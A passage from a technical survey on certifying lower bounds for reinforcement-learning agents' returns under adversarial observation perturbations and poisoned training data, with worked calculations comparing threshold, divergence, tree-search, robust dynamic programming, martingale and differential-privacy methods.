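Li and colleagues tested three tasks, with smoothing noise of 0.05 for Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft on a pad), 0.2 for CartPole and 0.5 for a machine replacement problem. They certified the Lunar Lander agents for the average return and for β = −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. For machine replacement, the risk-averse settings were β = −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6.

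Moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher certificates than risk-neutral training, even for the average return, especially at large budgets. On Lunar Lander, the average-return certificates rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The machine replacement certificates also fell at −0.8, and the paper describes similar trends for CartPole.

These values of β apply to rescaled rewards, and the paper does not give the scale. If CartPole returns were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a β of −0.6 would correspond to −0.003 per original point. The standard agent's U would then be 170, and the objective would be only mildly risk-averse. Without the scale, readers cannot use the advice to stop at −0.7 on another task.

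The large budgets on Lunar Lander also need care, since they ran up to 1, an attack ratio of 20. After 10,000 episodes, the highest valid certificate falls to 1% of the range at r = 5.6, which here is a budget of 0.28. The same limit applies to U, because U is never higher than the average return. Beyond that budget, valid curves for all the agents should nearly coincide.

If they stay clearly apart, the first thing to check is whether the program used the lowest sampled return as the floor. A cautious agent's worst sampled episode is likely to be better, so this mistake would favour risk-averse training at the largest budgets. The paper doesn't state which floor it used. For machine replacement, a budget of 1 gives an attack ratio of only 2, so that experiment is more informative.

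### Why caution might help

In the machine replacement problem, a machine passes through ten levels of wear, and at each step the agent either does nothing or repairs it. Repair costs 2, or 5 at the last level. The best policy is to repair once wear passes a threshold. According to Li and colleagues, risk-averse training lowers this threshold, which explains their results. An agent that repairs early is more likely to make the same decision when its reading is wrong. With too much risk aversion, it repairs so early that the extra cost outweighs the benefit.

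A small calculation supports the first part. Suppose the true wear is 8.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and an attacker lowers the reading by 0.5. An agent with a threshold of 8 repairs with probability 0.84 without the attack and 0.50 with it. With a threshold of 6, both probabilities are above 0.999. The attacker can still delay a repair when wear is near 6, but a delay at that level is less dangerous.

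(As printed, the wear formula never lets the machine reach the last level, so the cheapest policy would be never to repair it. The experiment presumably used a version in which the machine can fail.)

There is also a more general reason, which follows from the Kullback–Leibler certificate for the average return. That certificate maximises −ν ln E_p[exp(−J/ν)] − νr²/2 over ν. If we write β for −1/ν, the first term is the exponential utility without an attack. So for every β below 0 and every allowed attack,

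average return under attack ≥ U(β) − r²/(2|β|)

For the standard agent with β = −0.01 and r = 0.5, this gives 154.4 − 12.5 = 141.9. Training that raises U at some β therefore also raises a certified lower bound on the expected return.

The most useful β depends on the budget. For the standard agent, it is −0.0073 at r = 0.5 and −0.0129 at r = 1. This fits the reported pattern, in which caution helps more at larger budgets but too much of it hurts. This agreement does not prove that the same mechanism produced the published curves.

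The study shows one curve per training setting and reports no variation between repeated training runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance. It also does not test the trained agents against attacks or compare the results with the threshold-based bound, for either the average return or the exponential utility. Li and colleagues describe their work as the first effort, to their knowledge, to improve certificates and not just compute them, but Wang, Moore and colleagues had published a training method for that purpose in 2025.

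### One worst-case distribution for every increasing utility

The threshold method can certify U without any new optimisation. Its bounds G(S(x)), the lowest threshold probabilities that any allowed attack can reach, define a distribution of returns. For the standard agent at r = 0.5, this distribution assigns probability 0.634 to a return of 200, 0.240 to a return of 100 and 0.126 to a return of 0. Under any allowed attack, the agent's threshold probabilities are all at least as high as those of this distribution.

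Now let u be any utility that rises with the return. We can write u(J) as u(a) plus all the increases in u between a and J. Averaging over episodes under attack gives

E_q[u(J)] ≥ u(a) + ∫ₐᵇ u′(x) G(S(x)) dx

The right-hand side is the average of u under the worst-case distribution. Setting u(J) = −exp(βJ) gives the certificate for exponential utility. With β = −0.01, the average of exp(βJ) under the worst-case distribution is 0.3003, so U falls from 154.4 to 120.3.

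Kumar and colleagues apply their theorem to the whole distribution of returns but use the result only to bound the average. A short deduction extends the result to other utilities. The resulting bound is the best possible from the returns and r alone, because a single attack on the one-step game produces this entire distribution.

The same three probabilities also give certificates for other measures that cannot improve when returns get worse:

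| Measure for the standard agent | Without attack | Certified, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 175 | 150.8 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | 154.4 | 120.3 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.02 | 123.3 | 88.5 |
| Average of the worst 20% of episodes | 75 | 36.9 |
| Probability of scoring at least 100 | 0.95 | 0.874 |

Percentiles, which Wu and colleagues certify separately from the average, follow in the same way.

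The direct method must solve a new problem for each utility. Under the Kullback–Leibler limit, the distribution that minimises the average return assigns a probability of 0.162 to a return of 0, while the one that minimises U at β = −0.01 assigns it 0.183. For a hockey-stick divergence with a fixed λ, the worst distribution is the same for every increasing utility, but the best λ is 1.57 for the average return and 1.72 for U.

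The next table compares the resulting certificates for the standard agent at r = 0.5, assuming that the clean distribution is known.

| Method | Average return | Exponential utility, β = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 135.5 | 95.7 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 144.2 | 109.3 |
| Chi-squared | 146.4 | 114.2 |
| Hockey-stick, best λ | 148.5 | 117.4 |
| Threshold-based | 150.8 | 120.3 |

Sampling error matters more for a risk-averse objective because rare failures are weighted so heavily. A sample of 20 episodes from the standard agent has a 36% chance of containing no returns of 0, and a sample with none would typically give an estimate of U of about 176. Jonnalagadda and colleagues note that taking the logarithm of a sample average gives an optimistic estimate when β is negative. With 10,000 episodes and the 99% confidence band, the threshold-based certificate for U falls by eight points,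 to 112.3, whereas the one for the average falls by about five.

The band covers all thresholds at once, so every certificate derived from it holds at the same 99% confidence, even if the certifier chooses β after seeing the data. By contrast, if a certifier computes four separate certificates at 99% confidence, as for the four Lunar Lander objectives, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 4%. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) uses a band of this kind to predict how a new policy would perform from episodes played by an old one. The band gives simultaneous bounds on the mean, the variance, the percentiles and the average of the worst episodes. In tests that included a simulator of diabetes treatment, the bounds on the mean were competitive with those from a method designed only for the mean.

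The worst-case distribution does not give a lower bound on the mean-variance approximation to U, because that approximation can fall when returns improve. With β = −0.03, an agent that always scores 100 gets a value of 100. If it scored 200 in a tenth of its episodes and 100 in the rest, its value would fall to 96.5. To certify such a measure, we would have to search all distributions between the lower curve G and the corresponding upper curve, Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r), much as Chandak and colleagues search within their band. The exponential utility always rises when returns improve, so certifying it requires only the lower curve.

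## Long episodes and bounds that use knowledge of the environment

The threshold method and the direct method work for almost any task because they treat the episode as a black box. But they ignore how one step leads to the next, which can make their bounds much looser when episodes are long.

### How the attack ratio grows with the horizon

If the attacker has a fixed budget for the whole episode, r does not depend on the episode's length. With a limit of ε per step, however, the total budget is ε√T, so r = ε√T/σ. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, r is 0.71 for 200 steps and 2.83 for 3,200 steps.

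The effect on the certificate depends on how much the returns vary in longer episodes. The next table gives the threshold-based certificate for two agents, as a share of each agent's average return without an attack. The "streaky" agent is the standard CartPole agent stretched to T steps. It scores all T points with probability 0.80, half of them with probability 0.15 and none with probability 0.05. The "steady" agent earns each of the T points independently with probability 0.9, and its certificate is calculated with a normal approximation.

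| Steps T | r | Streaky agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.71 | 79% | 98% |
| 800 | 1.41 | 50% | 98% |
| 3,200 | 2.83 | 8% | 98% |

An attack lowers the average return by about r standard deviations, and r grows with √T. The steady agent's standard deviation also grows with √T, so its loss grows in proportion to T and remains the same share of the average. The streaky agent's standard deviation grows in proportion to T, so its loss grows faster than the average and soon takes up most of the return.

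### The full Pong game

Kumar and colleagues report one clear failure of their method, in the full game of Pong, which ends when one side has scored 21 goals. Their certificate for the full game did not exceed an undefended agent's average return under attack, although their certificate for one-point Pong did.

They offer two related explanations. The first is that the certificate must hold even for a game in which one perturbation affects all later rewards, whereas in Pong only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over from one point to the next. The second is that the budget needed to lower the average over many rounds grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate does not.

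We can test this on a game of 20 independent rounds, each of which the agent wins with probability 0.9, so that it averages 18 wins without an attack. At r = 1, letting the attacker use the full budget against every round gives a bound of 20 × G(0.9) = 12.2 wins. The total has a standard deviation of 1.34, so certifying the total gives about 16.7 by the normal approximation, or 16.6 with the exact probabilities. If the attacker has to split the budget evenly in advance, the ratio for each round is only 1/√20 = 0.224, and the average falls only to 17.1.

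The black-box certificate therefore allows a loss of 1.4 wins, compared with 0.9 for the even split. Ignoring the independence of the rounds weakens the bound but does not make it useless. The distribution of the total already reflects much of that independence, because the total of many independent rounds varies little.

The second explanation matters more. To reach a ratio of 1 in each of the 20 rounds, the attacker needs r = √20 ≈ 4.47 over the whole game.

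| Calculation | r = 1 | r = 4.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Full budget against every round | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Thresholds on the total, exact probabilities | 16.6 | 10.2 |
| Thresholds on the total, 95% band from 10,000 games | 14.9 | 0.2 |
| Budget split evenly in advance, exact probabilities | 17.1 | 12.2 |

At r = 4.47, the black-box bound is 10.2 if the distribution is known, but it almost disappears once we allow for sampling error. An event needs a clean probability above 0.999996 to keep a probability of one half under this attack, and 10,000 games are too few to establish that. Even if the agent won every round of every sampled game, no valid method using only the totals and r could certify more than 3.0 wins at 95% confidence.

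A certifier who knows that the rounds are independent and identically distributed can treat the 10,000 games as 200,000 samples of a single round, which raises the bound against the even split from 0.2 to 12.1. In this example, treating the game as a black box weakens the bound mostly through sampling error. The same may be true of the full Pong game, for which Kumar and colleagues used the confidence band, but their results do not separate sampling error from the other causes.

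### Attackers who split the budget as they go

The figure of 17.1 is for an attacker who fixes the split before the game. An attacker who sets each round's budget after seeing earlier results gains nothing, because each extra unit of squared budget spent on a round does less damage than the one before. By Jensen's inequality, any variation in spending therefore reduces the average loss.

An attacker who decides *during* a round can do more damage. Suppose the opponent misses the ball in half of the rounds, so the agent always wins those, and the agent wins the other half with probability 0.8. Its overall probability of winning a round is still 0.9. An attacker who waits to see which kind of round it is can save the budget for rounds the agent can lose. Using a tenth of the squared budget on each of the first ten such rounds lowers the average to 17.091, compared with 17.099 for the even split.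 The difference is tiny, but it means that 17.099 is not a valid certificate against adaptive attackers.

A valid proof would have to include the remaining budget in the state of the game and work backwards from the last round. For each round, it would need to bound the probability of winning and the budget left over jointly, because an attacker can trade one for the other.

A simpler argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each round equals half the average squared attack ratio used in that round, however the attacker chooses it. Adding these up over the rounds gives a bound of 16.5 wins, slightly below the 16.6 from thresholds on the total. This argument therefore does not improve on the black-box bound, even though it uses the fact that the rounds are independent. A better bound needs information about how a round unfolds.

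### Following every action the attacker could cause

Wu and colleagues certify the return in two ways, and only their tree search uses knowledge of the environment. Their Lipschitz bound on the average return uses a slope of (b − a)√(2/π)/σ, which is twice the smallest valid slope. For the standard agent at r = 0.5, this gives a bound of 95.2, whereas the smallest valid slope would give 135.1. With the per-step limits above, the streaky agent's bound reaches zero after about 480 steps. Wu and colleagues call the Lipschitz bound too loose for practical use.

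Their proof does not cover adaptive attackers, but the bound still holds against those with the same total budget, because it is never higher than the threshold-based certificate.

Their tree search uses much more information. At each step, the agent averages the network's estimated value of each action over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation, then takes the action with the highest average. Rescale these averages to lie between 0 and 1, and call the best v₁ and another action's v₂. The other action cannot overtake the best one unless the perturbation at that step is at least

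(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂)]

With σ = 0.2, v₁ = 0.9 and v₂ = 0.6, this radius is 0.103. The search follows only the best action when the per-step limit is below this radius, but must follow both actions when the limit is above it.

The search starts from the episode the agent plays without an attack. It puts the radius of every action the agent did not take into a queue, smallest first. It then raises the attack limit to the next radius in the queue, plays the new branches to the end and records the lowest return so far. This gives a list of attack limits, each with a lower bound on the return. If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch as soon as its total reward reaches the lowest return already found.

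This works only if transitions are deterministic, because the search tries each action once from each state, and one trial would not reveal all the possible next states if transitions were random. The search does not need the equations of the game, but it must be able to return to earlier states.

The tree search can certify returns where the black-box methods cannot. On Freeway, Wu and colleagues certified a score of 2 over 200 steps for an agent trained against worst-case perturbations, with σ = 0.75 and a limit of 1.2 per step. For the whole episode, r is then 22.6, and any certificate from 10,000 sampled returns is practically zero. The certified return equalled the return under an actual attack over a wide range of limits, so no better bound was possible at those limits. On Pong, the search found nonzero bounds only for small σ and weak attacks.

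Long episodes are still a problem because the number of branches can grow exponentially with their length. Wu and colleagues shortened CartPole and a driving task to ten steps, where almost every step earns a reward. Some searches took a few hours and others four to five days.

Their statistical confidence also falls as the search grows. Each estimate has an error probability of 5%, and they give the confidence of the whole search as 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of attackable states explored. With N = 14, this is below one half. Their per-step limit allows an attack at every step, although they argue that N is usually small because attackers can perturb only a few steps. Dividing the 5% among the estimates would remedy this, and with 1,000 estimates it would widen the margin on each one only from 1.2% to 2.2% of the value range.

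A more basic objection to deterministic games is that an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations, so no attack on the observations could affect it. Kumar and colleagues add randomness to the actions in their Atari games for this reason.

### Working backwards through uncertain transitions

Robust dynamic programming handles random transitions without following every branch separately. According to *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021), work on uncertain transition probabilities goes back at least to 1973, and Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed a fuller theory in 2005. This work originally addressed inaccurate models of the environment, not attacks on observations.

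For each state s, the method takes a set U(s) of transition probabilities that might be the true ones. It then works backwards from the end of the episode. If V_{t+1}(s′) is the lowest expected reward from state s′ onwards, the value one step earlier is

V_t(s) = min over P in U(s) of Σ P(s′)[reward + V_{t+1}(s′)]

V is zero after the last step, and its value at the starting state is the lowest expected return that any choice from the sets can produce. Most work in this literature is about finding the best policy, but a certificate only requires evaluating a fixed one. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites an example in which researchers compared the worst-case costs of two existing screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

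The backward calculation relies on rectangularity, which means that the worst choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) distinguishes (s, a)-rectangularity, where the choices for different actions in the same state are also independent, from the weaker s-rectangularity, where they can depend on each other.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small decision problem in which ignoring a known link between probabilities loosens the bound. One action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. A policy that picks between them with equal probability reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. If we take the worst case for each probability separately, both are zero. The bound then falls from one half to zero because we no longer require the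 two probabilities to sum to one.

An attack with a separate limit at each step is rectangular, because the attacker's choice at one step does not restrict its choice at the next. An attack with a total budget is rectangular only if the state includes the remaining budget. Grand-Clément focuses on infinite horizons, but the results also apply to finite horizons if each time step has its own copy of every state.

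A 200-step game shows what the extra knowledge is worth. The agent survives each step with probability 0.999, whatever happened before, and earns a point for each step it survives, so its average return is 181.2. If an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.05σ, the survival probability per step is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.999) − 0.05) = 0.99882. Working backwards gives a certificate of 178.0.

The black-box calculation uses r = 0.05 × √200 = 0.71 and gives only 148.5, even with exact probabilities. It also covers an attacker who divides the same total budget unevenly, but that explains little of the difference in this game, because attacking the early steps harder would lower the average by less than one more point.

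The sets U(s) are difficult to obtain because the certificate is valid only if they contain the true probabilities, including the effect of the attack. A state must also summarise everything relevant about the past. CartPole has four continuous variables, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives 100 million cells. For a game played from images, the method needs a much smaller description of the state, and the certifier must prove that this description leaves out nothing important.

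### Reward martingales

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, avoid calculating the exact value of each state. They train a neural network h that assigns a number to every state, then check that it satisfies an inequality. For a lower bound, every state before the end of the episode must satisfy

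reward now + average of h at the next state ≥ h at the current state

At the final states, h must stay between two constants. If the upper one is K, the expected return from a starting state s is at least h(s) − K, because the reward collected so far plus the current value of h never falls on average. This sum starts at h(s) and ends at no more than the return plus K.

Suppose an agent earns one point per step and falls with probability 0.01 at each step, with no limit on episode length. Let h be a constant c before a fall and zero after it. The inequality is then 1 + 0.99c ≥ c, which holds for every c up to 100. The true expected return is 100, but a smaller value such as c = 80 still gives a valid, though weaker, bound, so the network does not need to be exact.

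For this guarantee, Zhi and colleagues assume that the disturbance is random noise from a known distribution, such as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The guarantee does not cover an attacker, who could do far more harm by choosing the disturbance. To cover an attacker whose disturbance is limited at each step, we could replace the average of h with its minimum over all allowed shifts of the noise. The inequality would then be a one-sided version of the robust backward calculation.

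A program cannot check infinitely many states, so Zhi and colleagues check a grid and add a safety margin for the points in between. The margin grows with the grid spacing and with how quickly h, the policy and the equations of motion can change. If h falls steeply near the states where the pole tips over, the grid must be very fine. When the check fails, the algorithm refines the grid, adds the failing states to the training data and retrains h.

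The margin requires a policy whose action changes gradually with the observation. Taken literally, this excludes the paper's own CartPole agent, which switches abruptly between pushing the cart left and pushing it right. The method also requires deterministic equations of motion, a bounded state space and a separate proof that episodes end.

On four small control problems, they report that the bounds tightly enclose averages from 200 simulated episodes per starting state. Training and checking a lower bound took 1,616 to 2,302 time units, apparently seconds, for CartPole, compared with 670 to 1,225 for a task with two state variables. They attribute the difference to the check, which becomes much harder as the number of variables grows.

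### Teams of agents and poisoned training data

In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) extend the tree search to teams of agents. Statistical errors accumulate as the number of agents grows, and changing one agent's action may have no effect on the team's reward. They therefore use a procedure that controls the rate of false certificates and accounts for each agent's importance, then search for a lower bound on the team's total reward.

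In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded episodes, which an attacker can also poison before training. *COPA* (2022) was the first to certify general offline methods against such attacks. It trains policies on separate parts of the data, so that each poisoned episode affects only one part, and uses a tree search to bound the return. This search, like the one for observation attacks, needs deterministic transitions and a finite set of actions.

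Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bound the expected return instead and allow random transitions and continuous actions. They add noise during training, so that changing a limited number of recorded episodes or steps can only slightly change the distribution of trained policies. Differential privacy describes this change with two numbers, ω and ζ (they write ε and δ). The attack can multiply the probability of any event by at most e^ω and then add at most ζ. If returns lie between 0 and b and the clean average is E[J], their bound is

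e^(−ω)(E[J] − bζ)

With b = 200, an average of 175, ω = 0.5 and ζ = 0.001, this gives 106.0. A simple change improves it considerably. The shortfall b − J also lies between 0 and b, so their own upper bound applies to it, and the average return under attack is at least

b − e^ω(b − E[J]) − bζ

For the same numbers, this gives 158.6. With ω = 0.5, the second formula gives the higher bound for agents that average more than about 62% of the maximum. A certifier can compute both bounds and keep the higher one.

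Liu and colleagues report that their certificates guarantee a performance loss of at most 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in the earlier work. However, their expected return is an average over the randomness of training as well as over episodes. Someone who trains many policies and deploys one of them has no guarantee for that policy.

Wang and colleagues' recent certificates against observation attacks do not use knowledge of the environment in this way, and neither do those in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*.

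### The methods side by side

In the table, "clean returns" means a sample of returns from attack-free episodes, typically 10,000 of them.

| Method | Information needed | Attacker | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | Clean average, range of returns, r | Adaptive, total l2 budget | Expected return | Sampling episodes; very loose |
| Threshold-based | Clean returns, r | Adaptive, total l2 budget; other attacks if their worst-case curve is known | Expected return and any increasing utility | Sampling episodes |
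| Optimisation-based | Clean returns, lowest possible return, divergence limit | Any attacker within the divergence limit | Expected return or one chosen utility | Sampling episodes; choosing the divergence |
| Tree search | Deterministic environment that can return to earlier states, few actions | Adaptive, limit per step | Return from one starting state | Exponential in the worst case; up to five days |
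| Robust dynamic programming | Finite states, sets containing the true transition probabilities | Any choice from the sets at each step | Expected return | Grows with the number of states |
| Reward martingales | Equations of motion, limits on how fast they and the policy change, noise distribution | None, only random noise | Expected return from each starting state | Checking a grid over all states |
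| *COPA* | Control of training, deterministic environment, few actions | Poisons recorded episodes | Return from one starting state | Many trained policies and a tree search |
| Private training | Control of training, clean average return | Poisons recorded episodes or steps | Expected return, averaged over training runs | Many noisy training runs |
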